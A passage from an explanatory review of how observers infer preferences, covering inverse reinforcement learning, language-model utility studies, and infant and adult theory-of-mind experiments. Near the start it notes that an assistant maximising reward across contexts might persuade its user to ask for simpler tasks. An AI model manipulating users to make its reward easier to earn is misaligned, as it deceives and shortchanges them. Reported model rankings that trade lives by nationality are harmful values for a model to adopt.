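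Tan and colleagues point out another problem. An AI system that maximises the sum of such rewards across contexts gains by moving into contexts where rewards are easy to get. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to ask for simpler tasks. Tan and colleagues suggest designing systems that rank outcomes within a context but have no preference between contexts, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

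Language models that act as assistants face this problem in practice, because the same user may want blunt comments on a draft report and gentle ones on a poem. CUPID, a 2025 benchmark, gives a model past conversations in which a user expressed different preferences in different contexts. The model must infer which preference applies to a new request. The models tested at the time often failed to identify which earlier conversations were relevant. An observer that stores a preference for each context must therefore also recognise which context it is in.

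### Several intentions

*Multi-intention IRL* is a middle course between using one reward function for everything and using a new one for each trip. It assumes that a set of recorded trajectories comes from a small number of intentions, each with its own reward function, and that nobody has labelled which trajectory belongs to which intention. Most methods start with several candidate reward functions, group the trajectories by which function would most probably have produced each one, and revise the functions to fit the groups.

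Many of these methods need to know the number of intentions in advance. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) instead group trajectories by behaviour before inferring any rewards. They train a neural network to turn each trajectory into a vector, so that similar behaviour gets similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then finds groups of nearby vectors, and ordinary IRL infers a reward function for each group.

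They tested this on five simulated robots, using recordings from three or six expert policies per robot. The table shows how well the groups matched the true experts, with 1 being a perfect match. The reward-first method they compared against was Ess-InfoGAIL, which was also given a few labelled recordings.

| Robot | Behaviour first | Reward first, right number of intentions | Reward first, wrong numbers |
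|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 and 0.54 |
| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74 and 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.36 and 0.34 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 and 0.35 |

Pusher and Hopper were easy cases, since a standard clustering algorithm also grouped the raw recordings perfectly when it had the right number.

In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. The researchers trained six experts, but the method found 12 groups. Each expert sometimes bent the arm's elbow one way and sometimes the other, and the method put the two movements in separate groups. Mone and colleagues consider this a success because it lets a user choose how the arm bends.

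The result is mixed for an observer who wants to know about preferences. The true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target, so the method had inferred two preferences where there was one. Individually, its reward functions were further from the true one than those of the rival with the right number of intentions (0.71 against 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match). When the researchers combined each pair by taking the higher reward, the distance from the true reward function fell to 0.54. Grouping by behaviour could also mislead an observer of the tea drinker. Her trips for tea before the barrier and for coffee after it look like two intentions, although her preferences never changed.

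### One reward, varying foresight

An agent's behaviour can also vary because it doesn't always plan equally far ahead. In the first layout of the grid, the coffee shop is three steps away and the tea shop four. An agent that looks only three steps ahead will go for coffee, and the same agent looking four steps ahead will go for tea. An observer who assumes it always plans the whole route will think its preference has changed.

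Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, keep a single reward function and let the planning depth vary with the state. They extend adversarial IRL, training one policy $\pi^d$ for each depth $d$ on the sum of the next $d$ rewards:

$$G^{(d)}_t=\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta^k\,r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\sum_d p(d\mid s)\,\pi^d(a\mid s)$$

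Each policy has its own learned estimate of what comes after those $d$ steps. Another network, fitted afterwards, gives the probability $p(d\mid s)$ of each depth in each state. The researchers applied this to 52 people guiding a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving simulator. They measured how often each method's most probable action matched the person's, on maps and traffic scenarios held out from training.

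| Method | Pedestrian | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each run | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth from state to state accounts for about a third of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL in the pedestrian task and about half in the driving task, and the other changes to the method account for the rest. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions best, but when the models played whole runs by themselves, the new method came slightly closer than cloning to each person's success rate.

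If the inferred depth measures something real about people, it should be related to other facts about them, but the evidence for this is weak. People whose questionnaire answers indicated more impulsive movements changed their depth more when a vehicle was near. After the researchers controlled for task scores, this relationship was clear in the driving task but not statistically significant in the pedestrian task. The researchers also fitted a separate reward function to each task, so the study doesn't test whether preferences inferred from crossing a road carry over to driving.

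### Do language models have a ranking of outcomes?

Language models are convenient agents to study because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices:

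$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{(s_x^2+s_y^2)^{1/2}}$$

Here $m_x$ is the average utility of outcome $x$, $s_x$ is how much that utility varies between choices, and $\Phi$ converts $z$ into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes both have $s=1$ and one has an average utility higher by 1, the model picks that one 76% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. For the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest named the highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o making choices that implied it would trade about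 ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option would look indifferent. Later work shows that order and wording can greatly affect a model's choices. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that instructions phrased as commands seemed to favour the first option, while sentences with a parenthesis might favour the second. When asked which of two cities it would "put first", a model nearly always named the one that comes first alphabetically. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between sooner and later rewards in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted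 by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

These effects are probably strongest when the options are close. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the order of the options never decided the choice when one investment was better in both risk and return (0 of 1,260 comparisons), but it could when the model had to trade risk against return. An agent with weak but real preferences would show the same pattern.

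### A news article, a school essay and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare the same 50 outcomes, either in answer to a plain question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

The overall ranking of outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, whatever the model was writing. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also calculated exchange rates, which measure how much of one outcome is equal in value to another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI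 self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did not do so for any region when writing a news article, a Reddit post or a plain answer.

Rewording the question had much less effect than changing the task. In a related experiment, models compared countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered the answers of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in 37% of comparisons between tasks. Rewording the question did so in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%.

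An observer could therefore use the plain answers to predict that a model will rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a small sum of money in any of these tasks, but not to predict its exchange rates. Those rates may differ between tasks because the model's preferences depend on the task, or because the model is writing what it expects readers of a school essay to want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

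Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new options. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. A model with coherent preferences should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones when the alternative stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept all seven versions, including the original, in order in only 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. The test is strict, because one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. A utility function can therefore fit a fixed list of choices well and still poorly predict choices involving slightly different options.

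### From choices to effort

A person who badly wants a prize usually works harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first inferred the utilities of seven models from choices about policies and about saving lives in different groups. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers promised each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

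| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

Whether a model preferred the prize made no reliable difference to how well it wrote. The other rows rule out some simple explanations, since the models could write better when told to, and the judges could tell when they did. The models also wrote worse when the prize went to a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring the prizes altogether. Utilities inferred from the models' choices predicted other choices of the same kind very well, but they didn't predict how much effort the models made.

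Researchers who use language models to simulate people have found a similar gap. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) reports that models can give humanlike answers in isolated cases, but when they interact with other agents, they don't consistently behave as their apparent traits would predict.

### Goals that survive retraining

Language model training is too complicated for researchers to trace where a particular preference came from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used small agents with a known training history. They used reinforcement learning to train each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with a different object. The study included 298 agents, some of which were trained with a distracting object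 in the maze.

They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running each of 276 pairs 100 times. Nothing in training had determined how an agent should choose between the objects. Even so, for the 108 agents trained without distractors, a softmax choice model with a single score for each object correctly predicted which object was reached first more often in 89.7% of the pairs held back from the fitting. In this narrow sense, the agents had preferences that carried over to new choices.

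The agents' preferences depended on all of their training. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features that only the first object had. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In the version where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object with features $\phi$ changes the feature values $w$ to

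$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{v^*-\phi^\top w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $v^*$ is the value at which training stops. Training divides the shortfall equally among the object's features. Suppose $v^*$ is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the shortfall is 1 because "red" is already worth 1, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring 2, so the agent will choose the cross about 62% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

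The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others (shape usually mattered more than colour), and training on one feature to affect another. Using the same 57 parameters for every agent, the model predicted each agent's choices from its training history alone. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

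This suggests another way to predict what an agent will want in a new context. An observer usually knows little about how a person acquired their preferences, but the developer of an AI system has a record of its training. Brown and Young's agents all used the same type of network and training algorithm, and the researchers already knew which colours and shapes to include in the model. For a language model, researchers would first have to identify the corresponding features.

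## How infants and adults predict other agents

People have to predict each other's behaviour every day. A child who sees her father take the tea tin from the left of the shelf every morning could conclude that he likes tea, or only that he reaches to the left. Both conclusions give the same prediction until someone rearranges the shelf. Psychologists have tested which conclusion babies and adults draw.

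### Babies watching shapes in a grid

Infants can't say what they expect, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a toy bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the reach to the left was more like the movement they had seen before. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

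Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned experiments like this into short animations that researchers can show to infants and also use to test computer programs. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Eight videos show how an agent behaves, and the observer then sees an ending that fits this behaviour and one that doesn't. The benchmark's six tasks differ in what the observer has to understand:

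| Task | First eight videos | Ending that should be surprising | Did 11-month-olds look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent keeps going to one of two objects, in roughly the same place | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the other object | Yes |
| Multi-agent | Agent keeps going to one of two objects | The same agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | No |
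| Inaccessible goal | Agent keeps going to one of two objects | Agent goes to the other object when it could still reach the first | No |
| Efficient agent | Agent takes the shortest way round an obstacle | Agent takes its old path after the obstacle has gone or changed | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | Agent takes the same roundabout paths with nothing in the way | Agent still takes an inefficient path in a changed grid | Not significantly |
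| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | Agent fetches the key when it no longer needs it | No |

The goal-directed task is the most direct test of whether observers expect a preference to persist. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to its usual object, while in the unexpected ending it takes its usual path to a new object. An infant who had only memorised the path should be less surprised by the second ending.

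The results in the last column come from Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. They tested 58 infants over Zoom while the parents kept their eyes closed, with just under 50 infants in each task. An earlier experiment with 26 infants gave the same results for the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks. But the evidence about goals is fairly weak, because the difference in looking time only just reached statistical significance in both experiments.

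Infants expected the agent to want the same object as before in the goal-directed task, where the grid stayed the same except that the objects swapped places. They showed no sign of this expectation in the multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks, where the obstacles also moved. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have taken the new layout for a different place and not carried the goal over to it. If so, infants of this age infer a goal from behaviour but attach it to a context, which combines the two ways of storing what they have learned.

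These results have other possible explanations. The new agent in the multi-agent task appeared only in the expected ending, so infants may have looked at that ending for longer to see the newcomer. In the instrumental task, they may not have understood the key, since earlier studies used familiar tools or let infants try the tools first. A null result doesn't prove that the infants had no expectation.

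### Neural networks and a model built for the benchmark

Stojnić and colleagues gave the same videos to three neural networks. Each used the design from *Machine Theory of Mind*, which compresses an agent's earlier runs into a vector. Two were behaviour-cloning models that predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers measured each network's surprise as its largest prediction error in any frame.

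The networks had trained on thousands of simpler videos. In some, an agent chose between two objects right beside it, and in others it crossed the grid to reach a single object. The networks had to combine what they learned from both kinds, and they failed. In the goal-directed task, one cloning network predicted that the agent would return to the old place, whichever object was there now, and the other two networks favoured neither the place nor the object. In an unplanned comparison across all six tasks, a model that assigned no surprise to any outcome matched the infants more closely than any of the networks did.

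These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks date from 2021 and were trained on a narrow set of data, so their failures don't show what models from 2025 or 2026 would do. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* applied a video transformer, a newer type of network, to the same benchmark. The transformer matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, but an analysis of its errors showed that it tended to rely on quirks of the training videos.

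Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, took the opposite approach and wrote the idea of a lasting preference into the model. It extends inverse planning by giving each agent two properties that persist from one video to the next: a probability of choosing each object as its goal, and an efficiency, which says how directly it moves. In each video, the agent draws a goal from its probabilities and chooses its steps by softmax. If the observer is sure which object the agent was after each time, the probability that it will go for object $i$ next is

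$$P(i)=\frac{\alpha_i+n_i}{\sum_j(\alpha_j+n_j)}$$

Here $n_i$ is how often the agent has chosen object $i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets the observer's initial expectations. If there are two objects and both $\alpha$s are 1, the observer initially gives each object a 50% chance of being chosen. After the agent has chosen the same object eight times, the predicted chance that it will choose that object again is 90%. For a new agent, the prediction is 50% again. If the agent can't reach an object, the model removes that object and rescales the other probabilities.

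The table shows how often each method rated the unexpected ending less plausible than the expected one, across all the benchmark's videos. Guessing would score 50%. The efficiency row covers both efficient and inefficient agents.

| Task | Video prediction | Cloning, steps in sequence | Cloning, steps taken separately | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 47.6% | 48.3% | 26.3% | 99.7% |
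| Multi-agent | 50.3% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0% | 81.6% | 76.9% | 99.7% |
| Efficiency | 83.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% | 96.0% |
| Instrumental action | 79.9% | 77.9% | 67.0% | 98.5% |

The comparison was unequal because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the positions of the agents and objects, along with a hand-written description of how walls, keys and locks work, while the networks had to start from images. They acknowledge that preparing this information gets harder as environments become more realistic. Still, with the right structure, eight videos were enough for the model to learn an agent's preference.

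The model also did much better than the infants whose reasoning it was meant to resemble. The benchmark's correct answers came from earlier infant studies that used different displays, and the 11-month-olds clearly gave those answers in only two of the six tasks. A perfect score therefore isn't evidence that infants reason like the model.

The model's version of a preference is also cruder than the tea drinker's, because its probabilities ignore distance unless an object is completely out of reach. After eight trips for tea, the model would still assign tea a 90% chance of being the next goal, even if a new barrier made the detour so long that the agent would go for coffee instead.

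### When adults expect a habit

Knowing what an agent wants doesn't always help predict what it will do. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food, and a researcher then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but rats with extensive training kept pressing it. An observer who knew that these rats no longer wanted the food would have wrongly predicted they would stop.

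*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites this experiment as an example of habit, in which an agent repeats whatever has worked before without considering where it leads now. The paper tested whether people expect habits in others. In its first experiment, 264 adults looked at a map and watched someone take the same route between work and home, either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Among those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

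Most participants therefore expected the agent to plan, perhaps too readily. Gershman and colleagues mention research on virtual mazes suggesting that after nine repetitions, most people missed half of the shortcuts that opened later. The mazes were different, so the comparison is rough.

Repetition had a clearer effect when the researchers mentioned habits. They told 51 people that a commuter, Bob, might miss the shortcut if he had formed a habit. These participants put the chance that he would keep to his old route at about 30% after five days, and their estimates levelled off at around 50% as the number of days rose to 100. Another 33 people answered a version that didn't mention habits, and the number of days made no significant difference to their answers.

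People expected habits more readily in a story about a doorknob. A man starts a new job, and someone warns him that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely the wrong way) to 100 (definitely the right way). The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another:

| What participants knew about the man | Average prediction |
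|---|---|
| His doorknobs at home turn clockwise | 83 |
| His doorknobs at home turn anticlockwise | 41 |
| They turn anticlockwise, and he acts immediately | 33 |
| They turn anticlockwise, and he hesitates first | 64 |

Participants also expected more mistakes when he was thinking hard about a meeting. These adjustments are sensible because haste and mental load make people rely more on habit.

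A person's history can also help an observer tell a mistake from a preference. In another version, the man jams the door and traps a colleague inside. When his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise, 32 of 41 participants attributed the mistake to habit and only one thought he had meant to trap her. Participants in a separate group also blamed him less when his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise than when they turned clockwise. Participants probably assumed that few people want to trap a colleague on their first day at work. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to add this kind of normative assumption.

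### Scripts and lookup tables

Ullman and Bass (2024), in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, argue that people often don't think about others' goals. A customer whose barista asks "do you want milk with that?" probably recognises a script and replies without wondering what the barista wants or believes.

In one survey, 2,962 Americans estimated what share of their interactions in the past week had involved someone acting automatically. The answers averaged 44.5% but clustered around 30% and 70%. Many of the examples came from shops and call centres, but some involved family, such as a husband who makes listening noises while looking at his phone.

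In a second study, 309 people rated how automatic the speakers in short video clips seemed. They took about six seconds per clip, and the average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.94. Advertisements seemed the most scripted, and video blogs and commentary the least.

Such close agreement shows that people share an idea of what scripted behaviour looks like, but not that they detect it correctly. Ullman and Bass didn't check whether the speakers were following a script, and the survey relied on memory. They think people handle scripts with a different mental process from the one they use for beliefs and desires, but accept that their data can't settle this. The barista might also be following the script out of a desire to do the job well.

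People may also value an agent more highly if general rules produce its behaviour. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught volunteers a simple programming language in which coloured blocks steer a robot through a maze. The volunteers then watched two programs attempt the same maze and chose the better one. The programs in each pair differed mainly in one respect:

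| Difference between the programs | Chosen as better, first experiment | Chosen as better, second experiment | Chosen as solving more mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reaches the goal in fewer steps | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| One has fewer blocks | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| One would solve more mazes of other shapes | 62% | 62% | 63% |

The figures show the share of volunteers who chose the faster, shorter or more general program. In the last two rows, the programs performed equally well in the maze the volunteers watched, so the preference must have come from the code. This fits an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, but many people wouldn't call it intelligent.

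The preference for generality was modest, and the volunteers may not have based it on how many mazes a program would solve. Among the pairs that differed in generality, the number of people who chose a program as better didn't reliably rise with the number who thought it would solve more mazes. The volunteers could also read the code, which an observer of behaviour normally can't. The study therefore shows something about what people admire in an agent, but not how they predict its behaviour.

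### Changing what someone does

*Theory of mind* is the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists have mostly studied it as a way to predict people. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that it also serves to influence people, and that influencing them demands more of the observer's model than predicting them does.

In one example, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. If his friend Grace has noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck, she can predict that he will go north without thinking about his mind.

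Now suppose that Grace wants Harold to find the truck. She knows that he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park, so when he uses that door she can predict very well where he will go. But telling him to use it wouldn't help, because he would go out and turn north. She needs to change his belief about where the truck is, for example by telling him to look out of the south window. If she wants to keep the truck's location from their colleague Luke, she could say that someone is giving away T-shirts in the south car park, provided that Harold wants a T-shirt and Luke doesn't. She would be unlikely to come up with this plan from a record of past lunchtimes.

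Ho and colleagues contrast a causal model of the mind with two alternatives that take less computation. One is a statistical model, which people can use to predict what others will do but not to work out how to change it. The other is a habit of influence, such as repeating a phrase because it makes a friend smile, which works without any prediction. Ho and colleagues think people use all three, and turn to the causal model when a situation or goal is new.

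The argument is strong for a helper, who by definition wants to change what happens. But it shows only that helpers need to know the effects of their actions, and experiments can reveal some of these without a theory of the mind. If Grace had tried ten different remarks on Harold over the past month, she could repeat the one that worked. A causal model is most useful for a remark that nobody has tried. The model also doesn't have to contain a lasting preference, since Harold might want Lebanese food only today.

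### A small model for each situation

People can think about a friend looking for lunch, a chess opponent or two colleagues who misunderstand each other. No single diagram of beliefs and desires fits all of these, because they involve different numbers of people and different kinds of thought. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that people keep a small mental programming language, with words like "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses", and use it to write a short program for each situation.

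Their example of such a language is *memo*, a real programming language that several laboratories use to model social reasoning. Suppose that Ali is choosing a bar after work. He likes good bars but dislikes walking, so a memo program gives each bar $b$ the probability

$$P(\text{Ali chooses }b)\propto\exp\{\text{quality}(b)-\text{distance}(b)\}$$

If one bar scores 4 for quality and 2 for distance, and another scores 2 and 1, Ali goes to the first about 73% of the time. Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know where he will go. The programmer can place the whole model of Ali inside a "Zoe thinks" statement and assign a meeting a value of 10. Zoe's expected value is then 7.3 for the first bar and 2.7 for the second, so she chooses the first about 99% of the time. They meet on about 73% of evenings.

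In an ordinary language for probability models, a programmer can easily make the mistake of letting Zoe's choice depend on where Ali actually is instead of where she thinks he might be. The two will then almost always meet, as if she could read his mind. Memo detects this error and will not run the program. Anything memo can express could also be written in Python, so Chandra and colleagues regard these restrictions as what makes memo a theory of mind. ROTE, by contrast, writes its descriptions of agents in Python, which allows any routine.

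The language also lets an observer use conclusions from one situation in another. Suppose Zoe doesn't know where Ali works. If she meets him in a bar, she can infer that his office is probably nearby, and the next day she can look for him in another bar in the same area. The program for the second day is different, but it uses what she learned on the first.

This would let people model each context separately without learning each one from scratch. It would also explain how the same person can reason about a preference in one situation and leave it out in another. But the argument rests mainly on worked examples, which show that such a language could work but not that people have one. Every agent in the bar examples also plans, so those programs don't explain why people expect a man in a hurry to turn a doorknob the wrong way.

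### Should machines do the same?

The way people predict each other supports keeping more than one kind of representation and a way to tell which applies. Participants in the doorknob experiments treated haste, distraction and past experience as signs that a habit would override a plan. A machine that always infers a preference makes no use of these signs, and one that only copies behaviour may fail to predict when a habit will break. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices is one way to build the choice between representations into a program.

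But most of these experiments measured what people expect, not whether they are right. Looking times show what surprises an infant, and nobody compared the predictions about Bob's commute with a real one. When Jha and colleagues measured accuracy, people's predictions were no better on average than ROTE's. If people expect others to plan more than those others actually do, a machine built to reason like people would make the same mistake.

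People often have to judge a stranger from a few minutes of behaviour, so strong assumptions about goals help them. An observer with as many recordings as Google has can rely less on such assumptions. People can also use their own ability to plan when they predict someone else, while a machine might need a planner built for the purpose.

A machine that works with people has a reason to use their concepts, such as belief, even where a statistical model predicts better. If an assistant tells Grace that Harold will go north because he thinks the truck is there, she can correct the assistant if Harold doesn't think that, or correct Harold if the truck is elsewhere. If the assistant says only that he will go north, she has no stated belief to correct.
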